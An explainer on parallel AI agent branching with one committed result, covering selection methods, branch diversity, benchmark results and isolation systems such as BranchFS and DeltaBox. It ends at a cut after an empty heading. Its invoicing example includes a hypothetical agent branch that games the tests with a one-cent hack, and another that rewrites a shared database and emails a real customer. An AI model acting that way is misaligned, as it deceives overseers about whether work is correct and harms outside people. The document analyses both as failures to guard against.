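# Running several agent plans in parallel and committing only one

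## What it means to run several plans and keep one

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes a tool call, which is a request to run a command, open a file, query a database or use some other tool. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next call. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is finished or reaches a limit on steps or money. The full sequence of tool calls and results on one task is the agent's trajectory.

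When an agent follows a single trajectory, a bad decision at step five spoils everything that builds on it. The alternative is to start several trajectories from the same point, each with a different plan and its own copy of the files and data, and to make only one result permanent. Each plan running in its own copy is called a branch, and K is the number of branches. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, call this practice "agentic exploration". Their standard example is a coding agent that tries several repairs to a program at once and keeps the one that passes the tests.

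### One bug, three branches

Suppose an online shop's invoicing program fails one of its tests. In the test, a customer buys three items at $9.95 each with a 10% discount. The total should be $26.87, but the program returns $26.88 because it rounds each item's discounted price (from $8.955 to $8.96) before adding. It should add the discounted prices first and round only the total. The agent's task is to make this test pass without breaking the others.

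Branch A moves the rounding to the end of the calculation. This is the right repair, and it takes nine minutes because other parts of the program rely on the rounded item prices. Branch B adds a line that subtracts a cent whenever an order contains three discounted items. The patch is bad, but every test passes after four minutes because only one test in the suite involves a discount. Branch C acts on the theory that the shop's library for handling money is out of date. It installs a newer version, rewrites the price column in the database to match, and runs the checkout script, which sends a confirmation email to a real customer. After seven minutes the test still fails, and the branch ends without a fix.

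Keeping one of these and getting rid of the other two takes five steps:

1. Fork: the system freezes the shop's code and data as they stand and gives each branch a separate view of them.
2. Explore: each branch runs its own agent loop, and no branch can see or change another's work.
3. Select: something picks a winner. This selector may be the test suite, a trained scoring model, a second language model acting as judge, or a person.
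4. Commit: the system applies the winner's changes to the original, all at once, and they become visible to everyone.
5. Discard: the system stops whatever programs the other branches still have running and deletes their changes.

Wang and Zheng count only three phases (fork, explore, and commit or abort) because in their basic design the first branch to succeed commits. Selection should be a separate step, since a system can do everything else correctly and still make the wrong choice by keeping Branch B.

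In Wang and Zheng's design, the freeze in the first step keeps the original read-only while branches exist. Nobody can change the code the branches started from, so the winner's changes never collide with newer ones. Once Branch A has committed, Branches B and C are out of date because they started from code that is no longer current. If Branch B could still write its results, it might overwrite part of the good repair without any error message. A commit therefore has to disqualify the remaining branches at the same moment, not just clean them up later.

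### Three practices that share the name "speculation"

Engineers use the word "speculation" for several different practices, and the literature doesn't clearly distinguish them. In the software library that accompanies Wang and Zheng's work, the Speculate pattern races several candidates and commits the first success, while the BestOfN pattern commits the highest scorer. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) uses "agentic speculation" more broadly, for the whole stream of exploratory queries and partial solutions that agents send to a database while they work out what to do. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for predicting an agent's next step and starting it early. The differences matter to anyone building such a system because the practices have different benefits.

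In best-of-K, all K branches finish and the selector keeps the one with the highest score. The shop waits nine minutes for the slowest branch and uses 4 + 7 + 9 = 20 branch-minutes in total. The outcome is better on average than a single attempt would give, because only one of the three patches has to be good, but the selector has to identify that patch. A and B both get a perfect score on the test suite, so the shop needs another check, perhaps a reviewer who reads the code, to choose A over B.

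Liu and colleagues tried a version of this on BIRD, a benchmark for turning English questions into database queries. Several agents attempted each question independently, and an agent in charge picked one solution. Success rose with the number of attempts, by 14% to 70%, but that range also covers a second set-up in which one agent issued queries in sequence until it accepted a result. The two models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, were small even at the time, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger models.

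In a race, the first branch to pass a fixed check wins and the system stops the rest. The aim is to get a better outcome than a single attempt would, because any of the K branches may succeed, and to get it sooner than best-of-K, because the system doesn't wait for slower branches. With the test suite as the check, the shop's race ends after four minutes and uses 12 branch-minutes, but it commits the wrong patch. The result of a race can only be as reliable as the check. Unlike best-of-K, a race also favors shortcuts, because they usually take less time to write than repairs. If the shop adds one more test, with five discounted items, Branch B fails and the race continues until Branch A passes at minute nine. By then it has used the same 20 branch-minutes as best-of-K, so all of the saving came from accepting a bad patch.

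Starting predicted steps early is different because there is only one plan. Suppose an agent has just edited the discount calculation, and its large model will take thirty seconds to write the next request. A small, fast model predicts that the request will be "run the full test suite", and the system immediately starts the tests in a separate copy of the code. If the real request matches, the tests have a thirty-second head start. Otherwise, the system discards the early run and carries out the real request. The system can also run several guesses in parallel and keep whichever one matches the real next step.

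In lossless speculation, the system only compares its guess with what the agent actually did, without judging the quality of either. It can therefore reach the same outcome sooner, but can't improve it. An agent that would have written Branch B's patch on its own will still write it, only faster. Like the other two practices, lossless speculation requires that a wrong early step leaves no visible trace or that the system can undo it, which Ye and colleagues state as an assumption.

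### Why a branch is harder to throw away than an answer

Before agents were common, people sampled several outputs from a language model and kept one. For example, they would ask a model the same mathematics question ten times, keep the most frequent answer, and delete the other nine. Deleting them left nothing to undo, because they were only text.

A tool call can have side effects, meaning changes to something beyond the agent's own text, and these can cause problems before any branch is discarded. Branches A and B both edit the file with the discount calculation. If they share one copy, Branch B's edit, which loses a cent, can enter the file while Branch A is testing its rounding, so the test runs on a mix of both branches' changes. Each branch therefore needs its own copy so that its tests measure only its own changes.

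Discarding a branch undoes only the changes made inside its copy. Suppose the system copies only the source code folder. When it discards Branch C, it deletes the folder, but the price column that Branch C rewrote stays in the shared database. Branch C's change has now damaged Branch A, the one the system kept, because Branch A's patch passed its tests against the old column and now runs against the new one.

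Liu and colleagues describe a higher-stakes example, in which an agent must find a new crew for a delayed flight. The agent prepares several possible reassignments for a person to choose from, each involving dozens of updates across several databases. It can try them in parallel by forking the database, running each set of updates on its own fork, and rolling back (undoing) the updates. This is best-of-K with a person as selector, and it works as long as every consequence of a reassignment stays inside the databases. If a branch also sends a message to the pilots, restoring the database does not unsend it.

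Branch C's email belongs to the same class. The customer's inbox is outside every copy of the shop's environment, so discarding the branch doesn't remove the email. Effects that outlast the branch that caused them are residue. Wang and Zheng acknowledge this gap in their prototype, a branching file system called BranchFS. It isolates files, but anything a branch sends over the network survives an abort. They propose holding such actions back until the branch commits, but leave that to future work.

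### Processors, alternatives and file systems

Most of the ideas behind running several plans and keeping one are much older than language models. Tomasulo's 1967 paper, *An Efficient Algorithm for Exploiting Multiple Arithmetic Units*, describes how part of IBM's System/360 Model 91 computer could run instructions out of their written order. This was possible because many instructions in a program do not depend on each other's results. The hardware gave the arithmetic units several waiting places, where an instruction could sit until its inputs arrived while later instructions went ahead. For the sum A + B + C + D × E, the waiting places alone cut the running time from 31 machine cycles to 26. Every instruction that ran early was going to run anyway, so the hardware did not have to guess which ones would be needed. The difficulty was preserving the order where it mattered.

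A companion paper on the same machine, Anderson, Sparacio and Tomasulo (1967), describes the guessing. Programs contain conditional jumps, where the next instruction depends on a result that may not be ready yet. The Model 91 assumed that the program would not jump and went on in a "conditional mode", preparing the instructions that followed and fetching their data, while a lock stopped the arithmetic units from completing any of them. In case the guess was wrong, it also fetched the first instructions on the other path. When the missing result arrived, the machine either activated the conditional instructions or cancelled them. A wrong guess did little harm because none of the conditional instructions had been completed.

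Later processors can also undo work that followed a wrong guess. They keep instructions in their original order in a queue called the reorder buffer, and they make results permanent only in that order. Lecture notes from the University of Crete's *CS425 Computer Systems Architecture* call this step "commit", a word that designers of agent systems now use too.

All of this speeds up one course of action. In the late 1980s, Jonathan Smith and Gerald Maguire at Columbia University studied the concurrent execution of mutually exclusive alternatives, which is closer to the shop's three branches. Their alternatives were different methods for the same problem. They needed only one result and took the first to succeed, which makes it a race in the terms used above.

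*Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System* (Nightingale, Chen and Flinn, 2005) extended guessing with rollback to whole programs. A program that opens a file on a remote server normally stops until the server replies. Speculator, the paper's addition to the Linux operating system, instead predicted the reply, saved a checkpoint of the program, and let it continue. It usually predicted that the local copy of the file was still current, which is nearly always true because two people seldom change the same file at once. Speculator discarded the checkpoint if the prediction was right; otherwise, it restored the program to the checkpoint and repeated the operation. Saving and discarding a checkpoint of a small program took 52 microseconds, far less than a trip across the network.

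Speculator's handling of output is the part most relevant to agents. A program running on a guess could not write to the screen or send a network message until the guess proved correct, and if it tried something potentially unrecoverable, such as restarting the computer, it had to wait. If it signalled another program, the second program came to depend on the same guess, so Speculator took a checkpoint of that program too and could roll both back together. On file-system benchmarks, Speculator made the widely used NFS file system more than twice as fast over a local network and more than 14 times as fast over a connection with a 30-millisecond delay.

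Nightingale and colleagues had two advantages that agent builders mostly lack. Their guesses were seldom wrong, and all of a program's contact with the outside world went through the operating system, which could block it. An agent's plans often fail, which is the reason to run several, and a branch may need an outside reply, such as a booking number, before it can take its next step.

### How much agents branch in practice

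Neon hosts databases that users can copy, or branch, with little overhead. Liu and colleagues report in a single sentence of their paper that agents there created 20 times more branches than people did and performed 50 times more rollbacks. If both ratios cover the same users over the same period, agents rolled back about two and a half times as often per branch as people did.

The sentence gives no time span or absolute numbers, and it is unclear whether the ratios compare totals or averages per user. Totals would partly reflect how many databases agents create. When Databricks, a data company that two of the paper's authors co-founded, announced in May 2025 that it was buying Neon, it stated in its release that agents created more than 80% of Neon databases, according to PYMNTS's *Databricks Boosts AI Agent Business With $1 Billion Neon Purchase*. That is at least four agent-made databases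 for each one made by a person. If the 20-fold ratio compares totals, the ratio per database is therefore fivefold at most.

An agent may also fork a database to have a safe copy before a risky change, or to run tests without affecting the original, and never plan to compare that copy with another. So the Neon figures are decent evidence that agents make and abandon copies far more than people do, but weak evidence about how many of those copies are competing plans. Database researchers are still preparing for agents that do compare copies. *BranchBench* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, tests whether existing databases can keep up with agents that create, change, compare and discard many speculative states. Its five ready-made workflows include both deep chains of branches and wide sets of them.

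## Where to branch and how to make the branches differ

The three repairs to the invoicing program branched before any agent had opened a file. A system can also branch after writing a plan, at a single step, or repeatedly in a tree. The choice determines what the system must copy and how often a selector runs, and it limits how different the branches can become.

### Four places to branch

The simplest option is to branch on the whole task. The system copies the environment once, at the start, runs K complete trajectories, and then runs the selector once on the finished work. Every branch performs the full task, including opening steps that all of them repeat, such as reading the failing test. The copies have to be identical and separate, which is hard to ensure. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* that even agents in separate virtual machines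 can interfere with each other through a shared email account or shopping cart. Nothing in this arrangement makes the branches differ, so all K agents may pursue the same wrong idea.

Branching on the plan adds a stage in which a model writes K plans, and the system gives each plan its own copy of the environment. A selector can drop weak plans before they run, and it chooses among the results at the end. However, the model writes the plans before it has looked at the environment, so an agent may abandon its plan as soon as it finds something unexpected. The branches then become similar again.

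At a single step, the model proposes several next actions, a selector picks one, and the system carries out only that one. The system doesn't need to copy anything because it never carries out the rejected actions. The proposed actions are candidates rather than branches, so they aren't included in K here. The selector runs at every step, so it has a hundred chances to choose badly in a hundred-step task, and it must judge proposals without seeing their results.

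A tree search carries out several candidate steps, keeps the best few, and branches again from those. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) considers two kinds for agents. In beam search, a system might generate eight steps, keep the best two, extend each in four ways, and repeat. This requires a copy of the environment at every split, including half-finished files and running programs, and the selector has to score unfinished work. The survivors may also all descend from one early step, which narrows the search to a single plan. The other kind, diverse verifier tree search, divides the search into subtrees that don't compete with each other. According to *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), it does better than ordinary beam search on easy and medium problems when the budget is large. That evidence comes from mathematics, where a partial solution is only text and is easy to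 copy.

### Does choosing step by step tie the agent to one plan?

*GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for choosing at every step. It describes an agent that operates a desktop through mouse and keyboard, and argues that trying out whole sequences of actions in advance is impractical because actions often change the desktop irreversibly. Instead, the agent samples several proposed actions at each step, and a judge model picks the one that best fits the user's request and the current screen.

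Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues object that this commits the run to the agent's current plan. With the invoicing bug, for example, once an agent has begun to upgrade the money-handling library, as Branch C did, its eight proposals for the next action will mostly be ways to continue the upgrade. The judge can pick the best of them, but none moves the rounding to the end of the calculation.

Both methods have scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop applications. With GPT-5, step-wise GTA1 solved 63.4%, while choosing among ten complete runs of another agent, Agent S3, solved 69.9%. The 6.5-point gap overstates the difference between the methods because the agents also differ. A single run of Agent S3 solved 62.6% on average, nearly as much as GTA1 did with selection.

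Comparing each method with its own single-candidate baseline is fairer. Yang and colleagues report that using eight candidates per step instead of one raised GTA1's success rate from 41.3% to 43.4% with a 50-step limit, and from 43.4% to 45.2% with a 100-step limit. Eight candidates therefore helped about as much as doubling the step limit for the single-candidate agent. Selecting among whole trajectories raised Agent S3's success rate by 7.3 points. The two experiments still differ in model (GTA1's used OpenAI's o3), benchmark release, and number of desktops, since ten complete runs need ten and step-wise selection needs one.

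These scores fit the argument about being tied to one plan, but they don't establish it. A selector that compares finished runs also has information about what each run did to the computer, which alone could explain the larger gain. The scores do support the practical advice to branch on the whole task first where the environment can be copied.

Sampling more candidate actions can lower an agent's success rate. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had a browser agent sample several actions at each step, count each sample as a vote, and carry out the action with the most votes. On WebArena-Lite, success rose from 38.8% with one candidate to 43.2% with ten, then stopped rising. On Online-Mind2Web, whose tasks take about 17 steps on average, success fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with twenty, and the agent used 21 times as many tokens.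 The researchers suspect that differently worded versions of the same action split the vote.

A system that can't copy the environment can still avoid choosing blindly at each step by having a model imitate the environment and running the candidate trajectories there. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) tests this and finds that the results depend heavily on the quality of the imitation. With an inaccurate simulator, extra candidates helped little. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with sixteen candidates, a simulator that predicted each result in one shot scored 19.3, while one that first gathered evidence about how the environment behaves scored 89.5.

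### Why K copies of one mistake are worth one branch

Two agents that each solve 60% of tasks in a single run can benefit very differently from branching. On every task, each run of Agent X has an independent 60% chance of success. Four branches all fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 2.6%, so coverage (the chance that at least one branch is correct) is 97.4%. Agent Y always solves the same 60 tasks out of a hundred and always fails the other 40 in the same way, so its coverage stays at 60% however many branches it runs. A benchmark that reports only single-run success gives X and Y the same score.

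Real agents fall between the two, often closer to Y. If Agent S3's runs with GPT-5 were independent, each with a 62.6% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed on 98% of OSWorld tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured 74.7%, which is what about 1.4 independent runs would give. Even across ten runs, only 159 of 361 tasks had both a success and a failure. On the other 56%, the selector's choice made no difference. Outcomes varied even less on *Toolathlon*, a benchmark of tool use, where *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports mixed outcomes across runs for 22.5% of model-task pairs.

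*UpSkill* (2026) proposes thinking in terms of an "effective number of attempts", which discounts K for correlation in the way survey statisticians discount a sample of people from the same household. The survey formula is

K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs. At ρ = 0, K branches count as K; at ρ = 1, they count as one. At ρ = 0.5, ten branches are worth 1.8, and no number of branches is worth more than two. The formula is only a rough guide here, since statisticians designed it for averages and not for the chance that at least one run succeeds. But it shows why making the branches less alike can be worth more than adding branches.

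### Resampling, different plans, different models

The easiest way to make plans differ is to rely on chance. Language models pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (2024), a survey, distinguishes this kind of sampling from explicitly telling a model to produce various plans.

Branches that differ only by chance are often less varied than they seem. In *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching, with four branches per question. For one question, the agents had to find the number of a NASA award mentioned in connection with an article. All four branches opened with practically the same query, retrieved the same wrong number from a different paper, and used up their budgets without finding the right record. The questions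 that every branch failed tended to be those with the most similar first queries. The first query determines what the agent reads, which shapes everything it does next.

Their remedy, DivInit, changes only that first query. The model writes sixteen candidate queries in a single call, and a simple rule picks four that share as few words as possible. Each of the four starts a branch. On questions that require several linked searches, coverage rose by five to seven points on average for all but the smallest of the five models, at the same token budget. Raising the temperature improved ordinary sampling, but DivInit still did better. Repeating the selection at later steps added nothing, which suggests that branches stay different once they have read different things. The experiments covered only search and used small models (at most 12 billion parameters), so the gain may not carry over to coding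 agents.

In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues varied the plan and got a different result. Their system, M1-Parallel, runs several teams of agents at once, each with a coordinator that directs a web browser, a file reader, a programmer and a terminal. They tested it with GPT-4o on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use. Running three teams and combining their answers solved about three more of the 53 easiest tasks, five more of the 86 harder ones, and one more of the 26 hardest. When the system took the first answer instead, it solved about as many tasks as one team and was 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, at 1.7 to 1.8 times the cost.

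Zhang and colleagues then compared two ways to write the plans. In repeated planning, the coordinator answered the same prompt several times at a high temperature. In diverse planning, it saw the plans so far and had to write a different one. On the 53 easiest tasks, diverse planning had no clear advantage. If anything, repeated planning solved more, took less time and cost less. They think this is probably because some plans included unnecessary steps just to be different, and because the teams didn't follow their plans strictly anyway.

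The two results may differ because DivInit changes an action that the agent takes, while M1-Parallel changed a plan that the agent could ignore. DivInit also generates many candidates and then picks a varied subset, so no candidate has to be unusual just to differ from the others. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since the experiments used different models and Murali and colleagues mostly measured coverage, not final answers. A builder who wants variety should probably check whether the branches' first actions differ, rather than rely on differences between their plans.

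The third way to make branches differ is to run them on different models, which may have different weaknesses because of their training. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran four branches per OSWorld task, split evenly among the models in each mixture, and had a language-model judge pick one.

| Models (K = 4) | Coverage | Success after selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.7% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 69.9% |
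| Gemini 3 | 74.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 68.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5 + GPT-5 Mini | 74.1% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 + Opus 4.5 | 79.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5 + Gemini 3 | 78.5% | 67.3% |
| Opus 4.5 + Gemini 3 | 78.2% | 70.6% |
| Opus 4.5 + GPT-5 Mini | 75.6% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3 + GPT-5 Mini | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| All four | 80.5% | 68.4% |

Any two of the three strong models covered about four points more than one of them alone, with the same number of branches. Adding the weak model to GPT-5 gave no such gain. All four models together had the highest coverage, 80.5%, but a lower final result than Opus 4.5 alone. Coverage counts a task as solved even if only one branch in four got it right, and the judge then has to pick that branch over three wrong ones. The best final result, 71.6%, came from two strong models.

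However, the 1.7-point lead separating GPT-5 with Opus 4.5 from Opus 4.5 alone amounts to only six of the 361 tasks. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the table is better evidence for the general pattern than for any particular pairing. The pattern is that variety raises the highest achievable score, but a branch from a weak model takes the place of one that was more likely to be right.

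### Branching only where the model is unsure

Most steps in a long task are not worth branching on. For example, if an agent has just found the right file, sampling its next step eight times produces eight requests to open that file. Several methods therefore look for the few steps where the model could easily have done something else.

Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EGSS*, measure this with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If P(a) is the probability that the model will choose tool a next, the entropy is

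H = −Σ P(a) log P(a)

summed over all the tools. It is close to 0 when one choice is nearly certain and reaches 1.39 (with natural logarithms) when four tools are equally likely. In the trajectories they examined, most steps had low entropy and a small number had much more. Their method, entropy-guided stepwise scaling, branches only at the uncertain steps. There it samples four tool calls, and a small trained judge scores each one. The system then ranks the partial trajectories by those scores and the model's own probabilities, adjusts for length, and continues with the best K.

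They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects. It used 28% fewer tokens on average than running K separate attempts and covered more bugs. With K = 8, coverage rose from 74.2% to 78.8% for the model Kimi-K2-Instruct and from 76.6% to 79.6% for GLM-4.6. With the same selector for both methods, final success rose from 67.6% to 72.2% for Kimi and from 70.4% to 74.6% for GLM. The paper gives two figures, 70.6% and 68.4%, for what appears to be the same Kimi set-up at K = 4, so its small differences deserve some caution. The gains in final success at K = 8 are about twice that discrepancy.

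Lee and colleagues also use disagreement among sampled actions, but to decide when to call a better selector. Their browser agent samples several actions at each step. If most of the samples agree, it takes the popular action; if the votes are split, it uses a second model call to choose. Making that second call at every step can hurt, because it sometimes overrules a correct majority. The selective version beat majority voting by up to 11.8% and used fewer tokens than sampling uniformly. However, majority voting is a weak baseline, since it did worse than a single candidate on Online-Mind2Web.

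*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (Chen, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes Risa, a method that tries to keep an agent from repeating itself. Risa works on mixture-of-experts models, in which an internal router sends each piece of text through a few of many sub-networks. It records which sub-networks were active for each action and uses these records to compare actions. Unlike the entropy method, Risa samples sixteen candidates at every step. While the agent is exploring, it carries out the candidate whose record least resembles those of its recent actions. Once at least two candidates propose to write a patch, Risa favors one that resembles the other proposed patches. It makes four separate attempts at each task and then picks one final patch.

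The main reason to steer agents away from repetition is that it correlates strongly with failure. Among 1,021 runs, the least repetitive fifth fixed 33.8% of their bugs, while the most repetitive fifth fixed 5.4%. But stuck agents repeat themselves, so repetition may be a result of failure rather than its cause. Within a single step, the less repetitive candidates were no more likely to lead to a fix.

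With steering, 94% of attempts on a set of 80 hard tasks produced a patch, compared with 79% without it. It is doubtful that the patches were better. In a comparison on about 200 tasks, steering barely changed coverage for the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b (63.5% with steering, 63.0% without), and lowered it from 71.9% to 65.3% for the larger gpt-oss-120b. With the same final selector, the larger model's steered and unsteered attempts both reached 55.3%, but the unsteered ones needed only about a sixteenth as many candidate tokens per step.

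## Giving each branch its own files, processes and data

Three copies of the shop's source folder would keep the three repairs separate on disk, but the branches would still interfere with each other. Each branch starts the shop's web server to test its patch, and each server tries to listen on port 8000, the numbered address other programs use to reach it, but only one server can use that port at a time. The tests all read and write the same database. If Branch C installs its newer money-handling library for the whole machine, Branches A and B start using it too.

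A branch therefore needs its own files (including installed packages and build output), running programs, program memory and databases, and these must all match each other. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that if a system restores only the files or only the program, the program's memory no longer matches the files on disk. For example, if it restores only the files, a program that is still running holds in memory contents that no longer exist on disk.

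Keeping a branch's files, processes and data matched is hardest in a tree search, because the search often copies environments while programs are running. In the 30-round searches that Dong and colleagues recorded, the system saved its state an average of 26 times per search and went back to an earlier state an average of 28 times.

### Copying only what changes

Copying everything K times is simple but wasteful, because a branch changes very little. Dong and colleagues measured agents repairing real bugs and found that an average step changed 12% of the program's memory and about 0.005% of the file data. With copy-on-write, all branches read the same original, and the system makes a private copy of a piece only when a branch first changes it.

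Suppose the shop's folder holds 2 GB, and the discount calculation is in a 12 KB file. When Branch A first writes to that file, the system copies it into a storage area that belongs to Branch A and makes the edit there. When Branch B writes to the same file, it gets its own copy of the original, without Branch A's edit. One copy now rounds the total, and the other subtracts a cent. Branch C hasn't written to the file, so it still reads the original. The two edits have used 24 KB of extra space, whereas two full copies of the folder would have used 4 GB.

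The size of the copied unit also matters. If a branch changes one byte of a 1 MB file, a system that copies whole files copies 1 MB, while one that copies disk blocks copies about 4 KB. For source code, the difference is negligible. But if a database keeps 10 GB in a single file, a whole-file system copies all 10 GB the first time a branch changes a row.

### BranchFS step by step

BranchFS, Wang and Zheng's branching file system, copies whole files. It runs as an ordinary program on top of whatever file system the machine already has, using FUSE, a Linux feature that lets such a program answer requests for files. It handles the shop's three branches as follows:

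1. Freeze: the shop's folder becomes read-only for as long as branches exist.
2. Create: each branch gets an empty directory, its change layer.
3. Write: the first time a branch changes a file, BranchFS copies the file into that branch's change layer. All later reads and writes of the file by that branch use the copy.
4. Look up: when a branch opens a file, BranchFS checks the branch's own layer, then the layer of the branch it came from (if any), and so on up the chain to the original folder. It uses the first version it finds.
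5. Delete: if Branch A deletes an old rounding function's file, BranchFS can't remove the original, which the other branches still need. It puts a deletion marker in Branch A's layer. A lookup that meets the marker stops and reports that the file doesn't exist.
6. Commit: BranchFS applies Branch A's deletions to the parent, then copies in its changed files.
7. Invalidate: the commit also raises a counter on the parent. The next time Branch B or C tries to use a file, it gets an error.

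Branches can have sub-branches. Branch A could try two ways of moving the rounding, each in its own sub-branch. The better one would commit into Branch A's layer, and the shop's folder would stay unchanged until Branch A itself committed.

Wang and Zheng measured these operations on a machine with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory. Creating a branch took between 292 and 317 microseconds whether the original folder held 100, 1,000 or 10,000 files, because BranchFS only has to make an empty directory. Committing 1 KB of changes took 317 microseconds, and discarding them took 315. For 1 MB, committing took 2.1 milliseconds and discarding took 0.89. One call to a language model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so none of these operations would noticeably delay an agent.

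BranchFS may slow down reading. The machine's own file system read a 50 MB file at 8,800 MB per second, while BranchFS read it at 1,655 MB per second, or 19% of that speed, because every request passes through the BranchFS program. An option called passthrough lets Linux read unchanged files directly, which raised the speed to 7,236 MB per second, or 82%. However, Wang and Zheng note in a talk at Open Source Summit 2026 that passthrough requires an administrator privilege, so users without special rights, for whom they designed BranchFS, get the slower speed.

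A benchmark on one large file is also a poor guide to how a test suite will perform, since a suite may open thousands of small files. The paper doesn't measure that workload, so a builder should time the real test suite on BranchFS before relying on either percentage.

### Running programs and their memory

To discard Branch C, the system has to stop every program that the branch started. Linux can put programs into a group and stop the whole group at once, but starting a program and adding it to the group are separate steps. If Branch C's web server starts a helper program before being added to the group, the helper is not in the group either. The helper then keeps running after the discard and may keep port 8000 occupied.

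Wang and Zheng propose a new system call, branch(), which a program would use to request branches from the kernel, the core of the operating system. A single operation would create the file branches, start a program in each, and set up the grouping, so that no helper program could escape its group between steps. When they wrote the paper, branch() was "not yet implemented". By the time of the talk they had a prototype, a set of three patches to Linux 6.17. It creates branches in 61 to 70 microseconds in a virtual machine, and it stops the losing branches when one commits. It does not yet prevent one branch's programs from stopping another's, and it can't copy memory or create branches within branches. Wang and Zheng had not yet submitted the patches for inclusion in Linux.

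Copying a program's memory matters when an agent works in a long session with a program that is slow to start. Unix systems can duplicate a running program with the fork() call, which shares memory by copy-on-write. But fork() copies only one of the program's threads (the tasks it runs in parallel), so the copy of a complex program may crash or freeze. CRIU, the other standard tool, captures all the threads but writes the whole memory to disk.

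*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) combines the advantages of both. It builds on gVisor, Google software that imitates the Linux kernel inside an ordinary program. Because gVisor itself tracks every running program, open file and network connection, the system can duplicate them all at once and share the memory in 4 KB pages. Each branch also gets its own internal network, so all three of the shop's servers could listen on port 8000.

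They tested this on Innovus, a chip-design tool. Saving a session and loading it into a new copy of Innovus took 86.5 seconds, while forking the live session took 1.03 seconds, an 84-fold speedup. Six branches used 12.2 GB of memory after a round of edits, compared with 27.9 GB for six separate copies. Sharing saves less memory as the branches diverge. On a larger chip, the memory saved with six branches fell from 72% just after the fork to 34% after the edits. Forking speeds up only the copying, and Innovus spends most of a run laying out wires.

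Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for agents that often return to an earlier state. At each save, it makes the current change layer read-only, adds a fresh layer on top, and keeps a frozen duplicate of the running program. To go back, it switches to the old layers and forks the frozen duplicate, and it gives the program no new commands until both are in place. Going back takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds but doesn't delay the agent, because it happens while the language model is writing.

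This speed makes a large difference only to systems that save and restore often, such as tree search. E2B, which runs agents in small virtual machines, averaged 1.07 seconds per save and 0.42 seconds per restore in the same tests. At those rates, one of the recorded tree searches would spend about 40 seconds saving and restoring. A best-of-four run that starts every branch from one saved state would need one save and four restores, taking less than three seconds in total.

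### What a builder can use

The simplest option is a git worktree, an extra working folder that Git, the standard version control tool for source code, attaches to the same repository. *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, from Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, recommends one worktree per session so that edits in one session never touch files in another. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, offers a form of best-of-K through its /best-of-n command, which gives the same task to several models, each in its own worktree. According to Cursor's announcement, a parent agent comments on the results, and the user picks one or asks for a combination.

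Worktrees "isolate file edits", as Anthropic puts it, but the branches still share ports, the repository's history and its remote copy. Pushing changes from one branch therefore publishes them for everyone. A new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks, which usually excludes installed packages and files with passwords and settings. Cursor therefore lets each project supply a setup file with commands that install packages, copy the settings and update the database structure. If that file copies the same database address into every worktree, all the branches will write to one database.

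A container packages a program with its own files, installed software and, usually, its own network, so each branch can install packages and open port 8000 without affecting the others. Starting fresh containers takes a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds. Containers are much less suitable for branching mid-run. Docker, the best-known container system, can save a container's files but not its programs' memory, so the copy has to start the programs again. Saving can also be slow. In *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), saving a 2 GB container took 11.21 seconds, while the paper's own copy-on-write tool saved the file system alone in 66 milliseconds.

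A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, and a snapshot of it can include every running program. Firecracker, which many agent services build on, includes memory in its snapshots but leaves the disk to a separate mechanism. E2B's snapshots also include the disk. Guo and colleagues list E2B as unable to save the memory of running programs, but Dong and colleagues measured a self-hosted version that can, so a builder should test the version they plan to use.

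The table compares these options. The times for worktrees, containers and Firecracker are the ranges Dong and colleagues give, and the others come from each system's own tests. The workloads differed, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

| Option | Time to save or create | Time to restore | Separates | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | Files tracked by Git | Installed packages, programs, ports, databases |
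| Container (save and restart) | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | All files in the container, its programs and ports | Memory of running programs |
| Firecracker snapshot | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | Programs and their memory | Disk, unless saved separately |
| BranchFS | about 0.3 ms | – | All files in one folder | Packages outside the folder, programs, ports |
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms | Files, programs and memory | Anything outside the sandbox |
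| TimeTravelContainer | 1–3 s for a 5–9 GB program | – | Files, programs, memory and ports | Anything outside the container |

For the invoicing bug, it makes sense to give each branch its own container with a test copy of the database. All three branches start from the same state, so nothing has to be copied in mid-run. Worktrees would be enough if the tests needed no server, database or new packages. None of the options undoes effects on outside services, such as Branch C's email.

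### Databases that branch

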